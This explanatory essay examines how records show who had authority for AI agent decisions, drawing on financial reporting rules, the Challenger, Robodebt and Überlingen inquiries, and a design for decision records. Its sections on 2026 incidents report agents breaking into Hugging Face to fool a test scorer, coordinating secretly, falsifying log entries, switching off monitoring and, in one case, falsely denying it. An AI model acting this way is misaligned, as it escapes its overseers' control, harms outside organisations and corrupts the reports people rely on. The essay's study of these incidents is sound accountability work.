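Since January 2018, European financial regulators have required investment firms to report who or what was responsible for a trade. The rules are in Delegated Regulation 2017/590, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. A firm that executes a trade in shares, bonds or many other instruments must report the details to its regulator by the end of the next working day. By then the firm will seldom know whether anyone will question the trade, so it has little chance to adjust its report to suit a later dispute.

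Article 8 covers the decision to buy or sell. It appears in the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, as *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. The firm identifies the person or algorithm that made this decision in field 57 of the report. Under the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*, the firm uses field 59 to identify the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the trade, for example by choosing the exchange.

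Suppose a portfolio manager in the UK decides to buy shares for a client who has given the firm discretion over their investments, and the firm's algorithm chooses where to buy them. The firm enters the manager's ID, normally GB followed by her National Insurance number, in field 57 and the algorithm's ID in field 59. The algorithm's ID must be unique to each set of code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, and the firm must use it consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm.

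If a committee of five people chooses which shares to buy, the firm still reports only one of them. It must use criteria set in advance to determine who took primary responsibility, such as always naming the chair. This prevents the firm from choosing a convenient name after the trade has gone wrong. But the report can mislead readers about how the committee reached its decision, since the chair may have voted against the purchase.

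AI agents make these fields harder to fill in. The company that hosts an agent's underlying model may replace that model without the investment firm changing any of its own code. Article 8 refers to "each set of code or trading strategy", so firms and regulators could disagree about whether the agent then needs a new identifier. If it keeps the old one, the same identifier could refer to two systems that behave quite differently.

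Field 57 also doesn't cover agents that work for customers. It applies only when the investment firm decides for itself or under a client's discretionary mandate. If a customer's own agent tells a broker to buy shares, the broker leaves the field empty, and the report treats the customer as the decision-maker. This divides responsibility reasonably between broker and customer, but it doesn't help determine whether the agent exceeded the customer's instructions.

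Even a perfect report doesn't show whether the person it names had authority to make the trade. If the portfolio manager had a limit of £1 million and spent £3 million, the report would correctly identify her and look the same as one for an authorised £3 million trade. The rules are meant to help regulators detect market abuse. According to a 2025 EU regulation for crypto firms with a similar requirement, reproduced by Springlex (2025), regulators need consistent identifiers to detect such abuse, including manipulation by algorithms. For that, knowing which trades came from the same source is more useful than knowing whether each one was within its limit.

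The fields may change as regulators try to make reporting cheaper. The FCA proposed cutting its transaction reports from 65 fields to 52 in November 2025, and the EU's markets regulator opened a wider review of reporting in June 2025. A shorter report could be just as useful for tracing decisions if it kept fields 57 and 59.

Rules on algorithmic trading come closer to covering who had authority. *General organisational requirements*, the first chapter of the British version, requires a firm's compliance staff to have contact at all times with the people responsible for each algorithm and with those who can shut it off. Elsewhere, the rules require someone designated by senior management to authorise an algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. For every material change to the software, the firm must be able to show what changed and when, who made the change and who approved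 it.

If a trading limit blocks an order, the firm can override the limit, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. A firm that kept evidence of each step would have a record of the authority for the order and the conditions on it. Retailers have no equivalent duty for refund limits, although the same kind of record would have shown whether the limit that Tuesday was £300 or £500.

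### Naming the senior manager

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime starts with a named person and lists what they are responsible for. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before starting the job. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the person will manage, and the firm must revise it when those responsibilities change significantly. Banks and other large firms must also keep a map showing how responsibilities are divided among managers. An investigator can therefore usually find out who was in charge of an area on a given date.

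If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee the work effectively. The rule doesn't mention AI agents, but a manager who handed a task to one would struggle to argue that this removed the need for oversight.

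The case of Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, shows how this can work when a supplier runs the technology. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks, fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB obtained adequate assurance that its supplier was ready. The regulator didn't have to show that he caused the technical faults, because the case concerned his duty to oversee the supplier.

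The regime provides less evidence about a single decision by an agent. A statement of responsibilities may show that a manager ran a bank's complaints department, but not that she set the agent's refund limit or knew about it. The threat of a personal penalty gives her a good reason to keep evidence of what she approved and checked. That evidence is likely to be more useful than the statement, but its quality depends on the manager.

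The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, told Investment Week that it did little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Managers who don't know which steps count as reasonable can't be sure which records to keep.

### What regulators told firms about agents in 2026

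British regulators spent much of 2026 explaining how existing law applies to agents. In March the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published *The Future of Agentic AI*. The forum brings together the FCA, the competition authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator (ICO). PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* notes that the paper was meant to inform debate and didn't set policy.

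On 30 October the same four regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how current law and regulation apply to personal agents, which act for individual consumers. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers to explain what they expect from firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed a week later and is aimed at technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. Firms must work out which of these activities need the regulator's authorisation, and an agent that doesn't need it at launch may need it later as it develops. A firm's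 manager can't waive this requirement, so an agent could act exactly as the customer and the manager had agreed while the firm had no legal right to offer the service. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA also reminded firms that regulatory duties stay with the business and its senior managers.

In October the ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and reached outside systems (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely points out that the enquiries involved no penalties or findings of a breach. The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory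 code. The law firm Ashurst expects the ICO's code on AI and automated decisions to raise the standard for compliance considerably, and says it could carry weight as evidence in enforcement. The code would be an obvious place to specify how firms should record who had authority to decide.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, gave more specific advice in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026. The framework recommends limiting an agent's permissions and linking its identity to a person, department or supervising agent. It also advises organisations to record the authority that people delegate to agents, which is close to what a later reader needs. But the framework is voluntary, so a firm that ignores it may have poor records without breaking any rule.

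### Would the records show authority?

The mandatory regimes differ most in how much they would reveal about the authority behind a particular decision.

| Required record | Who or what does it identify? | Does it show authority and its conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act log for most high-risk systems | Nobody, unless the firm adds names | No, mainly events |
| AI Act log for remote biometric identification | The people who verified a match | No, although the law requires those people to have authority |
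| Financial transaction report | The person or algorithm responsible for the decision and for its execution | No, the report leaves out mandates and internal limits |
| Change record for a trading algorithm | The people who made and approved the change | Partly, for the software but not for each trade |
| Senior manager's statement of responsibilities | The manager in charge of an area | Partly, for the area but not for each decision |

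A supervisor can learn more by combining these records. Suppose an investment firm's agent buys £2 million of shares when its limit is £1 million. The transaction report identifies the agent, the change record shows who approved that version of the software, and the statement of responsibilities identifies the manager in charge. But the records may not show the limit. If someone can change it in a settings page without altering the software, the firm may not treat the change as material, and then no record has to show what the limit was at the time of the trade. Even when the limit is on file, the supervisor has to match it to the right agent and the time of the trade. An auditor would have to judge whether the combined records settle a particular claim.

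Regulators have some good reasons for not demanding more. Transaction reports work partly because millions of them have the same fields, whereas every firm has its own limits and mandates. A regulator can ask for records of these during an investigation, which takes less work than collecting them for every trade, but only if the firm has kept them.

### When someone else has the evidence

The firm that must answer to the regulator may never have had the evidence of how an AI system reached its result. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log only inputs and outputs, and not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. The missing records may be spread across several suppliers, or nobody may have kept them.

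The AI Act deals with this only in part. Deployers and providers must each keep the logs they control, and a provider's instructions must, where relevant, explain how deployers can collect and interpret logs. If the recruitment agency's agent relies on a model hosted by a third company, the agency could keep every log it controls for six months and still have no record of which model rejected the applicant. But a supplier's records may matter less for showing who had authority than for explaining the outcome. The agency wrote the policy on disability adjustments and can keep a dated copy without anyone's help. It needs the supplier mainly to show what information reached the agent and which instructions were in force when the agent acted.

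Contracts can fill some of the gap. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to include rights of access, inspection and audit when the services support a critical or important function. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a supplier that handles personal data on another organisation's behalf to act only on documented instructions. Those instructions are a record of delegation, although they may be too general to settle whether the supplier's agent had authority to make a given decision. Inspecting a supplier's files also won't show which model version was used if the supplier never recorded it.

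The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company gave only a general explanation and said its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. One reason was that the lender would generally not have the information needed to explain the score, so the applicant would have had nobody to ask.

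The ruling helps the applicant by placing a duty to explain on the company that has the evidence, but it can also make it harder to say who decided. Even if only a bank officer had the authority to refuse the loan, data protection law can treat the scoring company as having made a decision too. A complete record would therefore name both.

### How much may a firm keep?

In Europe, data protection law limits a firm's ability to record everything its agents do and keep the records indefinitely. The GDPR requires firms to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. British law has the same principles. Firms must also be able to demonstrate that they comply, which requires keeping some records.

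The conflict is smaller for records of authority than for most other records an investigator might want. To show that the £420 refund was authorised, the retailer needs to keep the mandate, the limit, any revocation, the result of the fraud check and the relevant times. It doesn't need the customer's whole conversation with the agent or the photograph of the smashed vase, although it may have other reasons to keep them for a while. It can also identify the customer by a code and store the key separately. The GDPR would still apply, because the retailer could reconnect the code to the customer, but fewer people would see the customer's details.

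Staff names are also personal data, but they are harder to leave out because a record of who approved something is not much use if nobody can identify the approver. In another 2023 case, the Court of Justice considered who may see such names. An employee of Pankki S, a Finnish bank, who was also a customer, learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data and wanted to know who they were. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not generally to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions. The exception was if he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the employees' own rights had to be taken into account. So a firm may need to record a name for its regulator that it can refuse to give to the customer.

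How long to keep the record depends partly on whether the law sets a period. Investment firms must keep data about their orders and transactions available to regulators for five years, and the GDPR accepts such a legal duty as a basis for keeping personal data. The retailer has no such rule for its refund mandates, so it would have to justify a period itself, for example by citing the six years English law usually allows for a contract claim. The GDPR lets a firm refuse to erase data it needs to bring or defend a legal claim, but that doesn't justify keeping every conversation in case someone sues.

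If the deployer of a high-risk system deletes the logs after six months, it may meet the AI Act's minimum but be unable to answer a claim that arrives in the third year. It could delete the detailed logs on schedule and keep a shorter record of the mandate, limits and approvals for longer. It would have to choose what goes into that record before deleting the logs, usually without knowing which decisions anyone will challenge.

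## What does an organisation learn by tracing authority after an incident?

Most organisations consult records like these only after something has gone wrong, often when there is no lawsuit. They want to prevent a repeat, so they look for what failed, such as a seal, a formula or a network control. How people came to accept the risk is a separate question, and answering it can lead to a different fix. Two public inquiries into older disasters show the difference clearly, because the investigators could question witnesses and read internal papers. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 raise the same questions about agents, but there is less outside evidence about the people involved.

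### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In June, a presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former US Secretary of State, reported that a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed. Rubber seals called O-rings should have kept hot gas inside the joint, but they sealed more slowly in the cold.

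The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA in writing not to launch if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C). Managers at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters challenged this. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and withdrew the advice, although some of their engineers still objected. The NASA managers did not pass any of this on to the more senior officials who approved the launch. The commission concluded that those officials were highly unlikely to have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

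The officials had the authority to approve the launch, but they did so without hearing the main objection. The failed joint showed that NASA needed a new design, but only the account of the decision showed a need to change who heard about warnings. The commission therefore recommended that NASA record its flight readiness reviews and set up a safety office reporting directly to the head of the agency. It also found that a manager had repeatedly waived a formal launch restriction on the joint without senior officials knowing, so it asked for a policy on how NASA imposed and lifted such restrictions.

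### Robodebt's missing legal basis

Australia's Robodebt scheme is closer to the case of an AI agent because software did much of the work, although it used only simple arithmetic. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. The scheme took the income their employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and averaged it across the fortnights. If the average was higher than the person had declared, the government treated the difference as a sign of overpayment. Someone who worked for six months and properly claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have been earning all year. Unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old, they received a bill. According to the Federal Court in 2021, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

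The scheme had no legal basis for debts that relied only on averaging. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and an average could not prove that. This fault is not apparent from those figures alone, and staff could not have fixed it by checking the sums or averaging better data.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, traced how this happened and reported in July 2023. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, devised the scheme in 2014. That December, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that the averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, received a briefing that said the proposal would need new legislation, and he approved further work on it. The version that went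 to Cabinet weeks later said that no legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging. Cabinet approved it, and the government announced it in the May budget.

Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled when he failed to ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected this and said he had relied on his department. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell had told the inquiry that it was an oversight.

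The warnings continued after the scheme started. In early 2017, when the scheme had become a public controversy, lawyers at Social Services produced new advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The commission found that officials then misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government kept averaging and did not appeal against those rulings. An appeal might have produced a binding precedent. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave Social Services a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

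The bills alone were enough to show that the government should stop sending them and refund the money. The commission's account of the Cabinet decision led to a further recommendation, that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful and include any legal advice on that point. The commission specified that this question is separate from whether Parliament has to authorise the spending. Under this rule, ministers would have had the December 2014 advice in front of them when they decided.

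### Identifying the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face had decided that OpenAI's agents should break into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It had authorised the agents to attack the test's targets in an isolated environment and to fetch software packages from an internal service, but not to communicate with one another, reach the open internet or enter another company's systems.

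Some of this unauthorised activity began in May, when agents in other training runs started leaving notes for one another on the package service. They didn't need to break in, because OpenAI had given them a login for fetching software. Like the payroll clerk who can open every salary record, they had access but not the right to use it in that way. Many agents shared the login, so a log entry under it would not by itself show which agent had acted.

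Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, completing in hours a reconstruction that would usually take days. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. The company needed nobody's permission to shut an intruder out of its own systems.

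The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had turned up the same account and the address of OpenAI's package service. Neither company had made the connection from its own records, and identifying whose agents they were had taken nine days from the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and four from the public announcement.

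### What METR and Redwood reconstructed

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. They used more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to work out what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

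The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of the work. In the investigators' random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that coordinator. The agents used terms such as "owner" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other's work. The coordinator had no authority to attack Hugging Face, so it could not delegate that authority to others, although the arrangement resembled delegation. The agents' recorded reasoning indicates that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

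Agents managed to falsify some entries in these records, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that any removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the text.

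### Who could have stopped the test?

By then there was little doubt that the agents had lacked authority, so OpenAI could learn more from what its staff had known and decided before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the package service, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage, and replaced it with a rebuilt version the next day.

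The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not realise that the agents had a message board or why their communication mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

As with Challenger, the people who saw the evidence were not the ones in charge. But in its account of 27 June, OpenAI doesn't say who had the right to stop the run, or whether the on-call staff were making the decision or advising someone else. The outside investigators could not settle these questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, and the company's own investigation was outside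 their scope. The evidence about the human decisions therefore comes from OpenAI, which made them.

The break-in itself suggested stronger isolation and better monitoring, and OpenAI has worked on both. In its report, OpenAI also promises to clarify "decision rights", meaning who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart, which a network diagram of the attack would not have suggested. Responders who receive the most severe alerts can now end an experiment, and OpenAI expects the teams to pause it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The same history may matter in California's lawsuit, but OpenAI could change these rules without waiting for a court.

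Sometimes an organisation lacks the technical means to stop an agent, rather than clear authority to do so. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the obstacles were mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, but mostly technical for agentic systems. The coding depends on the models' reading of incident reports, and a case can lack both authority and technical ability. Still, the results are a good reason to build a working way to stop agents as well as name someone to use it. OpenAI says it is developing tools that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

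After OpenAI's disclosure, its competitor Anthropic also searched its old records, roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Without the transcripts, Anthropic would have had much less chance of finding incidents that nobody had noticed at the time.

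### Taking an instruction as permission

On 20 October OpenAI described two smaller incidents in which agents had genuine instructions but interpreted them too broadly. In the first, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), someone had told an agent not to send messages while it searched the history of a workplace chat. On 3 October, while repairing a testing system, the agent treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. OpenAI discovered the second incident on 6 October. An agent moving a program to a new version had removed the program's monitoring to match an example, then told the user that it had not removed it.

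The users had authorised a repair and a migration, but nobody had authorised either agent to weaken the monitoring. In the first case, an order to keep quiet during a chat search could not reasonably cover security alerts during a later repair. The second case is less clear, because an instruction to copy an example might, read literally, include omitting whatever the example omitted. But a contractor who noticed that this would remove a safety monitor should have asked first. According to ABC News, both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards.

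An agent's own account is weak evidence, and the false denial made the second incident harder to detect. A user who believed the denial would have thought the monitor was still there, but the changed code showed that it was gone.

Tracing the permission shows that agents given ordinary coding instructions could change a safeguard. OpenAI could have missed this if it had looked only at the result and switched the monitoring back on. An organisation can address the problem by requiring separate approval for any change to monitoring, whatever else it has told the agent to do. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable and developing tests for a tendency to evade it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, so a general rule is more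 useful than repairing the two cases separately.

OpenAI does not yet know why the agents did this. They may have been too persistent in carrying out their instructions, which the company calls potentially "benign", or they may have some tendency to avoid oversight. The answer will matter for how OpenAI trains future models, but it doesn't affect the finding on authority, because either way nobody had given the agents permission.

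### The danger of looking for someone to blame

Many safety researchers distrust investigations that concentrate on individuals. If staff expect punishment, they have a reason to hide mistakes and near misses, which are often the best warnings an organisation gets. Finding a culprit can also end an inquiry too early. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the NASA managers had largely followed the agency's rules, and that over several years they and the engineers had come to treat damage to the seals as normal. If Vaughan is right, dismissing the managers would have left their successors with the same habits.

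Keeping more records can add to the problem. Shi and DiFranzo cite research which found that keeping records for accountability can make staff worry about surveillance and provoke resistance. At OpenAI, the on-call staff who saw no need to stop the run would be the easiest people to blame for the July incident. But replacing them would not have given the next shift a clearer rule about when to stop a run, or brought the message board to their leaders' attention.

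Aviation has dealt with this for decades by separating safety investigations from blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of investigating an air accident is to prevent others, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators still trace decisions in detail. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone that night, covering two workstations while a colleague rested and technicians did maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told one crew to descend while their cockpit warning system was instructing them to climb.

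The German investigators looked beyond the controller's late instruction and found that the company's management had for years tolerated leaving one controller on duty at night while the other rested. They also found that the international rules were unclear about what pilots should do when a controller contradicted the cockpit system, and called for a rule that pilots follow the system. In this case, asking who had permitted the staffing arrangement shifted attention from the controller to his managers. But in 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the crash killed the controller. A Swiss court convicted four of the company's managers in 2007, in proceedings separate from the safety investigation.

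That is a good answer to the objection, provided the organisation keeps the two kinds of process separate. Witnesses will soon stop talking to a safety investigator who passes their statements to the disciplinary department. A no-blame inquiry would have been a poor substitute for the Robodebt commission, which had to determine whether officials had misled the people overseeing them. Aviation's approach, often called just culture, allows punishment for gross negligence and deliberate violations but not for honest mistakes.

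Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on every consequential AI decision, but they don't want that person to take the blame for an institution-wide failure. They would judge the decision by how the person made it, such as whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing. For 27 June, this would mean asking what the on-call staff could have known then, without relying on what everyone learned in July. Judging people by results alone also gives them a reason to avoid difficult decisions, as when a surgeon keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

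### When a record can change nothing

Even a fair investigation with excellent records may have no effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues call what a record provides "answerability", and argue that it becomes accountability only if the explanation can lead to consequences such as a correction, compensation, a change in the institution or a penalty. They also warn that recording objections after a decision makes it look as if the organisation listened to its critics, when the criticism came too late to change anything.

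The 2014 advice, the tribunal's rulings and the 2018 draft all explained what was wrong with Robodebt, but the scheme continued. The tribunal could cancel an applicant's debt, but it had no power to end averaging for everyone else. Even after the Royal Commission, the consequences were uneven. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct, but it couldn't penalise those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

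The no-blame tradition offers a practical way to impose consequences without punishment, though. European air accident investigators can't order an airline or a regulator to act, but under EU law, whoever receives a safety recommendation must reply within 90days, stating what they have done or are considering, or why they will take no action. Someone must then make a new decision and record their reasons, whether or not anyone was at fault. A company could easily adopt the same rule for its internal reviews.

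AI companies have no comparable system for incidents such as the one in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish what an agent did, whether its training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could provide basic facts sooner. The July investigation was a narrower one that excluded OpenAI's planned remedies, so it could not assess whether the new decision rights would have stopped the run on 27 June.

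## What must the record of a single decision contain?

The outside investigators at OpenAI reconstructed what happened from a thousand transcripts. Nobody will do that for a disputed refund, so a reviewer will mostly depend on what the retailer wrote down at the time. Brandes argues that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and result, but often lose the record of how someone applied a particular rule to those inputs and within what limits.

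When that step is missing, people tend to read too much into the result. In one of Brandes's examples, a company "releases" an image for a campaign. The licence covers one web page in three countries for six months, but a colleague who sees only the word "released" may assume they can use the picture in adverts too. Similarly, someone in finance might take "approved" on a refund to mean that a member of staff had checked the claim.

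Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain, bound, re-derive and challenge the decision using only the record and the items it cites. Explaining the decision means showing why it came out as it did, bounding it means telling what it can and can't be relied on for, and re-deriving it means applying the same rule to the same material. A record of a decision that nobody could repeat exactly can still be sufficient if it states this and gives the reason. The reader then knows that the decision took judgement, which is better than assuming it was a calculation.

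Brandes limits this kind of record to unsettled claims, meaning claims that no one could have decided by looking at the thing or mechanically applying an agreed rule. If the retailer refunded every parcel that the courier had scanned as lost, an ordinary log would be enough. The decision about the smashed vase needs a fuller record because the agent had to judge from a photograph whether the damage happened in the post.

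### The £420 refund as a record

Brandes derives ten questions from the four uses by a removal test. A question belongs on the list if a reader whose record contains only the answers to the other nine cannot do at least one of four things: explain, bound, re-derive or challenge the decision. The table gives all ten answers for the refund, in the history where the limit was £500, no fraud review was open and the mandate was still in force.

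| Question | Answer for the refund | What a reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What was asserted, and by whom? | The customer claimed £420 because a vase had arrived smashed | What the agent was deciding |
| 2. Why was the claim not already settled? | The photograph showed the damage but not when it happened | That the decision took judgement, and how firm it was |
| 3. On what material did the agent decide? | The photograph, the order, and a fraud check at 11.19 that found no open review | The chance to check or dispute the evidence |
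| 4. Who or what decided? | The refund agent, version 8, under mandate 12 from the head of customer service | Whom to question, and whether they had the right to decide |
| 5. Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Mandate 12 allows refunds of up to £500 if no fraud review is open. £420 was within the limit, and the agent judged that the vase had broken in the post | The means to repeat the decision or find a mistake in it |
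| 6. What resulted, and where and for how long does it hold? | One refund of £420 on this order, to be paid by 11.25 that day | Whether a later or second payment was covered |
| 7. What does the result not establish? | That the courier was careless, or that this customer's other claims are genuine | A warning against reading "approved" too broadly |
| 8. What must stay true? | The mandate is in force, its limit is at least £420, no fraud review is open and nobody has already refunded the order | A way to tell that the approval has lapsed |
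| 9. Can someone re-derive it? | Yes for the limit and the fraud check. A second look at the photograph might come out differently | Whether a different answer next time points to an error |
| 10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Staff can report a wrong limit or a missed review to the head of customer service. The customer can ask the complaints team to correct the amount | Somewhere to send an objection |

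Software could fill in most of this from data the retailer already has. The entries also let a reader tell the four histories apart. A fraud review opened at 10.50 should appear in the 11.19 check, and a mandate revoked at 9.00 fails the conditions in the eighth answer. The fifth answer gives the limit that the retailer's log left out.

Brandes doesn't claim that these ten questions are the only possible ones. The questions took shape alongside a record format Brandes had already designed, so it proves little that the format has a section for each. Nobody has yet tested whether people do better at the four tasks with such a record than with an ordinary one.

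### Who decided, under which rule, and what had to stay true

For accountability continuity, the record must show who decided and where their right to decide came from. Brandes's format is awkward for agents because one of its checks requires the issuer of a decision to be the named authority. That suits a reviewer who decides in their own right, but the refund agent has only delegated authority. If the retailer entered the agent as the issuer and the head of customer service as the authority, the record would fail the check. It would pass if the retailer entered the agent as both and cited the mandate as the rule, but a reader would then have to open the mandate to find a person.

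When a model only advises, Brandes would list its output as evidence and state separately who adopted it and under which rule. If the agent recommended the refund and a team leader approved it, the recommendation would go under the third question and her name under the fourth.

The record must give the rule's version as well as its name, since a retailer may use more than one refund limit in a month. It must also connect the rule to the facts, which some legislatures already require of officials. When an Australian statute requires written reasons, a general law of 1901 requires those reasons to state the findings on important facts and refer to the evidence for them.

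The conditions that must stay true until the agent acts are the easiest part of the record to forget, because they were all true when it decided. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and then waits for approval. Its decision depends on five conditions: the order arrived, it was defective, nobody has refunded it yet, £80 is within the limit, and the agent still has authority to pay refunds. If the customer changes their display name or someone cuts the limit to £90 while the agent waits, the refund can still go ahead. It must not go ahead if someone cuts the limit to £50 or another worker refunds the order first.

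Lyu and colleagues built a system that stores these conditions with the pending action and rechecks the ones that a change could affect. In 210,000 simulated runs, it gave the right response every time. A simpler method, which made the agent start again whenever anything had changed, also stopped every bad action but held up all 84,000 actions that were still fine. However, the runs repeated only 15 cases, and the developers had written out the conditions by hand, so the system can't recheck a condition that nobody listed.

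The record should show when the agent last checked each condition, because a condition can change unnoticed between that check and the payment unless the payment system checks it too. The table therefore includes a time for the fraud check.

### A false record and a wrong decision

Brandes separates four properties that people easily confuse. *Conformance* is what software can check without understanding the rule, such as whether every required answer is filled in and the dates are in order. *Adequacy* is whether the answers are specific enough to use. Only a reader can judge this, because an answer like "contact the responsible reviewer" fills the space for challenges but would fit any decision. *Fidelity* is whether the record is true. The *merits* are whether the decision was right. A sufficient record must be adequate and true, but the decision it describes can be wrong.

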